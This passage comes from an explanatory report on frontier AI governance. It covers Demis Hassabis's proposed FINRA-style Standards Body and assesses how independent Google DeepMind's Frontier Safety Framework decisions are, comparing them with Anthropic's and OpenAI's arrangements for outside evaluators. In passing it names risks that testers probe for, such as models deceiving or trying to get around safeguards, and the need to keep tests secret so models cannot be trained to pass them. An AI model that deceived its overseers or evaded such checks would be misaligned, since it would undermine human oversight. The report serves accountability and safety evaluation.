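The most detailed plan came on July 14, 2026, when Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's funding too. Hassabis told Axios that independent experts would hold a majority on its board, which would also include people from industry, government and the open-source community.

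In the first stage, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The Standards Body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security tests. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

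Once the tests had proved reliable, leading models would have to pass them before release in the US market. This would apply to foreign models and to models whose weights anyone can download. The voluntary stage resembles the June executive order, including the 30-day period. The compulsory stage would be a much larger change, because the Standards Body could refuse a model that Google's governance function had accepted.

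Hassabis would let the Standards Body set one threshold outright, the benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Unlike a CCL, this threshold determines which models need testing and does not mark a particular dangerous ability. But to set a compulsory pass mark, the body would also have to decide how much danger is too much. Google now makes a similar judgement about CCLs and residual risk, and in his earlier comparisons Hassabis had not clearly given that judgement to anyone outside the companies. He does not say where the pass mark would lie, or whether good safeguards could allow a model with dangerous abilities to pass.

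The plan also does little about models that companies use internally. Google could use a model that speeds up AI research for months before the Standards Body saw it, and until then Google alone would judge whether the model had reached the AI research CCLs. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary". He does not explain who would decide this, or how they would know a slowdown was needed without access to unreleased models.

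Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories before publishing the plan. He told Axios he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, but as of early December it does not exist.

### Objections to the plan

Several of the industry figures whose reactions 葉 collected doubted that companies could regulate themselves. An analyst at the research firm Gartner argued that profit-making companies must put their shareholders first, so only outside regulation can protect the public. The chief strategy officer of Tribeca Softtech expected a body like FINRA to reflect its members' interests, because members' views tend to dominate the working groups that write standards. An independent majority on the board would reduce this problem, though the companies would still pay for the work. The Tribeca executive nevertheless preferred quick,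 imperfect standards to perfect ones that arrive late.

The chief analyst at Greyhound Research said other countries may distrust tests led by the US government, which might put intelligence and industrial policy ahead of privacy, reliability and liability. This is a serious problem for Hassabis, who wants the American body to be the starting point for international standards. The export-control order against Anthropic probably made it worse by showing foreign customers that Washington could cut off a model overnight.

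The chief information officer of Acceligence was more hopeful and suggested the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a better precedent than FINRA. American nuclear operators set up the institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it organises peer reviews of their plants. The comparison is encouraging, but those plants also answer to a federal regulator that can shut them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency closer to that regulator, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

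Hassabis kept campaigning after he stepped down as chief executive in August. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reported that he was using his move away from daily management to press for independent oversight. When Amodei spoke about slowing AI development in September, Hassabis responded that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

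In October, Hassabis said regulation needed to be balanced against the opportunities of AI, The Irish Times reported in *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). On December 1, he reposted a message about AI from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called regulation and governance "very important", IT之家 reported in *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

### Do these calls conflict with Google's own rules?

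Google DeepMind credits Hassabis as one of the leaders of the work on versions 1.0 and 2.0 of its rules, and he was still chief executive when it published version 3.1 in April 2026. Under all these versions, Google judges its own models. Three months after version 3.1 appeared, Hassabis proposed that an outside body should be able to overrule the company.

Critics could reasonably call this a conflict. Google could adopt much of the July plan without waiting for a Standards Body. It could promise to give every new frontier model to CAISI or the British institute 30 days before release and to hold the release until the testers had finished, but the Framework does not include this promise.

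Hassabis can arguably run a company under weak rules and, without contradicting himself, ask for stronger ones that bind everybody. He describes the laboratories as being in an "extremely intense" race. If Google alone let outsiders block its releases, its rivals might get ahead, and the public would gain little. Google also cannot hand a decision to a body that does not yet exist.

This defence is fairly convincing on the power to block a release, but much less so on disclosure. Telling a government in confidence that a model has reached a CCL would burden Google far less than a delay would, and would give its rivals little advantage. Google could remove the word "unmitigated" from its clause without waiting for anyone else.

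## How independent do outside assessors find the decision?

Independence could mean four things here:

1. The people who decide work separately from the team that builds and sells the model.
2. Some of them come from outside the company.
3. Outsiders review the evidence and can say in public whether they agree.
4. Someone outside the company can block a release.

A company can meet one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a council of Google executives could work separately from the Gemini team but have no outside members, and a reviewer who sees all the evidence may have no power to delay anything. Outside assessors have written mostly about separation and outside review, and much less about outside members, perhaps because no version of the Framework mentions any.

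### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

The first critic, writing online in May 2024 within days of the release of version 1.0, called it weak and unambitious after comparing the six-page document with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. The critic thought the planned tests for dangerous abilities were reasonable, but objected that Google DeepMind had described its aims without committing to anything. The company was still exploring outside evaluation and accountability, and it hadn't promised to publish its results or to announce that a model had reached a threshold.

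Google DeepMind addressed part of this in later versions. Version 2.0 recommended a level of security for each critical capability level (CCL) and had a governance body review safety cases, but outside review remained optional. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed another signal of how close a model was to a CCL. Version 3.1 also leaves the choice to Google.

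*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) quotes passages from twelve companies' policies, including version 3.0 of Google's, without scoring them. Under accountability, the only passage it quotes from Google's policy is the clause on informing governments. Several other companies say who decides. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to its chief scientist, Naver leaves it to the board or the board's risk committee, and Microsoft gives it to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Naming a decision-maker tells outsiders whom to hold responsible, but it does not make that person independent. A chief scientist, for example, is hardly separate from the people who build the models.

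SaferAI, a nonprofit, compares AI developers' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In 2025 it gave Google DeepMind 20%, behind Anthropic (35%), OpenAI (33%) and Meta (22%). Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments. SaferAI was probably rating version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, and it updated its ratings in July 2026, so the score may have changed.

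At the end of 2025, when version 3.0 was current, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published a more detailed SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic had documented anything like an executive risk officer. The study found it unclear across the industry who had the final decision or a veto.

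The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence the institute collected up to June 3, when version 3.1 was already in force. Google DeepMind came third with a C, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It received a C for its safety framework and a C- for governance and accountability.

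The C- covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers, so it is only partly relevant to the decision's independence. Whistleblower protection matters because an employee who thinks Google has wrongly cleared a model needs a safe way to say so. Google had not published a whistleblower policy, though Anthropic and OpenAI had.

When the institute assessed decision-making under safety frameworks, it found that Google had no clear decision-making authority and no internal or external audit mechanism. The institute could not tell which body inside Google was able to halt a deployment "independently of executive leadership". It recommended that Google appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

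Google's framework had earned a D+ in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), when version 2.0 was current, and a C+ in the winter edition, after version 3.0. The later drop from C+ to C may mean little, because the panel gained a new member and each expert decides how to weigh the evidence. But one reviewer complained that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework.

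*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and does not give GovAI's official view. It calls version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, mainly for its lower tier of thresholds and stronger security, but finds external accountability limited. Google doesn't explain when it would consult outside experts, what role they would have or what they would be allowed to see. The review adds that the new governance section doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 3.1 is still current, so these gaps remain.

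These assessments overlap more than one would expect from their number. The Future of Life Institute took its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the grading. All the assessors also rely mainly on what companies publish. A poor grade therefore shows that outsiders can see little independence in Google's decision, but it doesn't prove that the decision lacks independence. For example, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think named the council behind the release decision, though version 3.1 doesn't name one.

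### Assessors who had advised Google

Google DeepMind thanked seven organisations for their input to version 2.0 of the Framework, including METR, GovAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Some of the Framework's assessors have therefore also contributed to it.

Being acknowledged does not mean they approved the text. Google DeepMind has not said what each of them advised or whether it took the advice, and organisations that comment on a draft usually do not control the final version. The acknowledgement also does not cover versions 3.0 and 3.1.

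Few groups have the expertise to judge these policies. METR proposed the idea of such policies in 2023, advised Google on one, compares policies across the industry, and now assesses Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside. It depends on developers for access to their models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. There is no evidence that this softened its comparison, but softening would be hard to detect because the comparison doesn't give grades. The GovAI team member was openly critical even though GovAI had given input earlier. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, which gave Google its low marks, are not among the seven.

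The Future of Life Institute found that payments from developers, including Google DeepMind, limited the independence of outside testing. A paid test can still give the right result. Auditors in other industries also take fees from the companies they audit, but those companies usually can't choose to go without an audit.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI compare

| Test | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
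|---|---|---|---|
| Separate deciders | Version 2.0 named councils; version 3.1 names nobody | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under its 2025 policy | A Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership can override |
| Outside members | None named | Both deciders work for the company | Outside experts may advise the group |
| Outside review | Testers chosen by Google, which summarises their results | METR has employee-like access and publishes its findings, with redactions | Four assessors with agreed tasks can publish, with redactions |
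| Assessors can block a release | No | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI are not clearly better than Google at separating the decision from management. Their policies give more detail about who decides, but Anthropic's chief executive is one of the deciders, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety group. In 2024 OpenAI also gave a board committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, the power to delay releases. The committee's members are outside the management but still sit on the company's own board.

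The larger difference is in outside review. Anthropic commits to seeking outside review, under certain conditions, of its Risk Reports, which set out the overall risk from its models. METR carried out several such reviews over the past year. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators could see that material and publish their conclusions.

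The first assessment under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a question close to the one behind one of Google's CCLs. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on the redacted material. For Google's finding on Gemini 4 Argon and AI research, readers have only Google's own account.

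OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

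OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether its models are aligned and whether its safeguards work during training and internal use. They aren't designed to check whether a model has reached one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. If Google copied the arrangement exactly, outsiders would examine its models' behaviour, but its staff alone would still judge whether a model had reached a CCL.

Google does not appear to have announced anything similar by early December 2026. The nearest thing is a promise its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made in late September, when he signed a White House accord that commits companies to internal controls, independent audits and board-level scrutiny, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Six AI companies joined the accord, which is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).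 The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way to keep its promises under the accord. Google could do the same, or it could hire an auditor to check only that it follows its own procedures. That audit would address one of the Future of Life Institute's complaints, but it would not show whether Google had judged a particular model correctly.

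*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests that use secret questions. These tests make outsiders' scores more trustworthy, but they don't show the testers the company's internal evidence or how it reaches a decision.

### The case for keeping the judgement inside

Google has good reasons to make the first judgement itself. It has the model, the records of how people use it and the data on its own research, and some of this would be dangerous or commercially damaging if it leaked. Google also has to answer to regulators if the judgement is wrong.

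Its staff are probably also better at drawing out what a model can do. A test reveals only the abilities that the tester manages to bring out, and the people who trained a model know which tools and instructions improve its performance. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, which would have required more hard tasks. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It relied partly on evidence from Anthropic to reach that conclusion, so it would have needed the company's help even if it had been the sole judge of a threshold.

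These reasons support having the company do much of the testing, but they are weaker grounds for leaving its conclusion unreviewed, because better access would remove some of the outsiders' disadvantage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, partly because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations. But the argument fits Google's CCLs on AI research well, because a model could reach them while only Google was using it.

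GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that assessors work inside companies continuously and report in detail at least every quarter. It also calls for a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns, which the GovAI team member found missing from version 3.1. Such a procedure could give outsiders real influence without letting them block a release, for instance by requiring that objections go to the board before launch.

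Giving outside assessors access may still achieve little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessors may not accomplish much if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Assessors with good access can catch mistakes and wishful thinking, but they may be as unsure as the company about what the evidence means. Much of the redacted evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

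Another common defence is that the science is immature, and Stelling and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the low scores. But their results suggest that it doesn't excuse weak governance. They calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk, so nobody in the industry does this well, and Google can fairly argue that the methods don't exist yet. But it would get 75% for governance, against a median of 20%, and the study suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. Google may be unable to quantify "severe" harm, but it could still say who decides that a model has reached a CCL and who hears objections.
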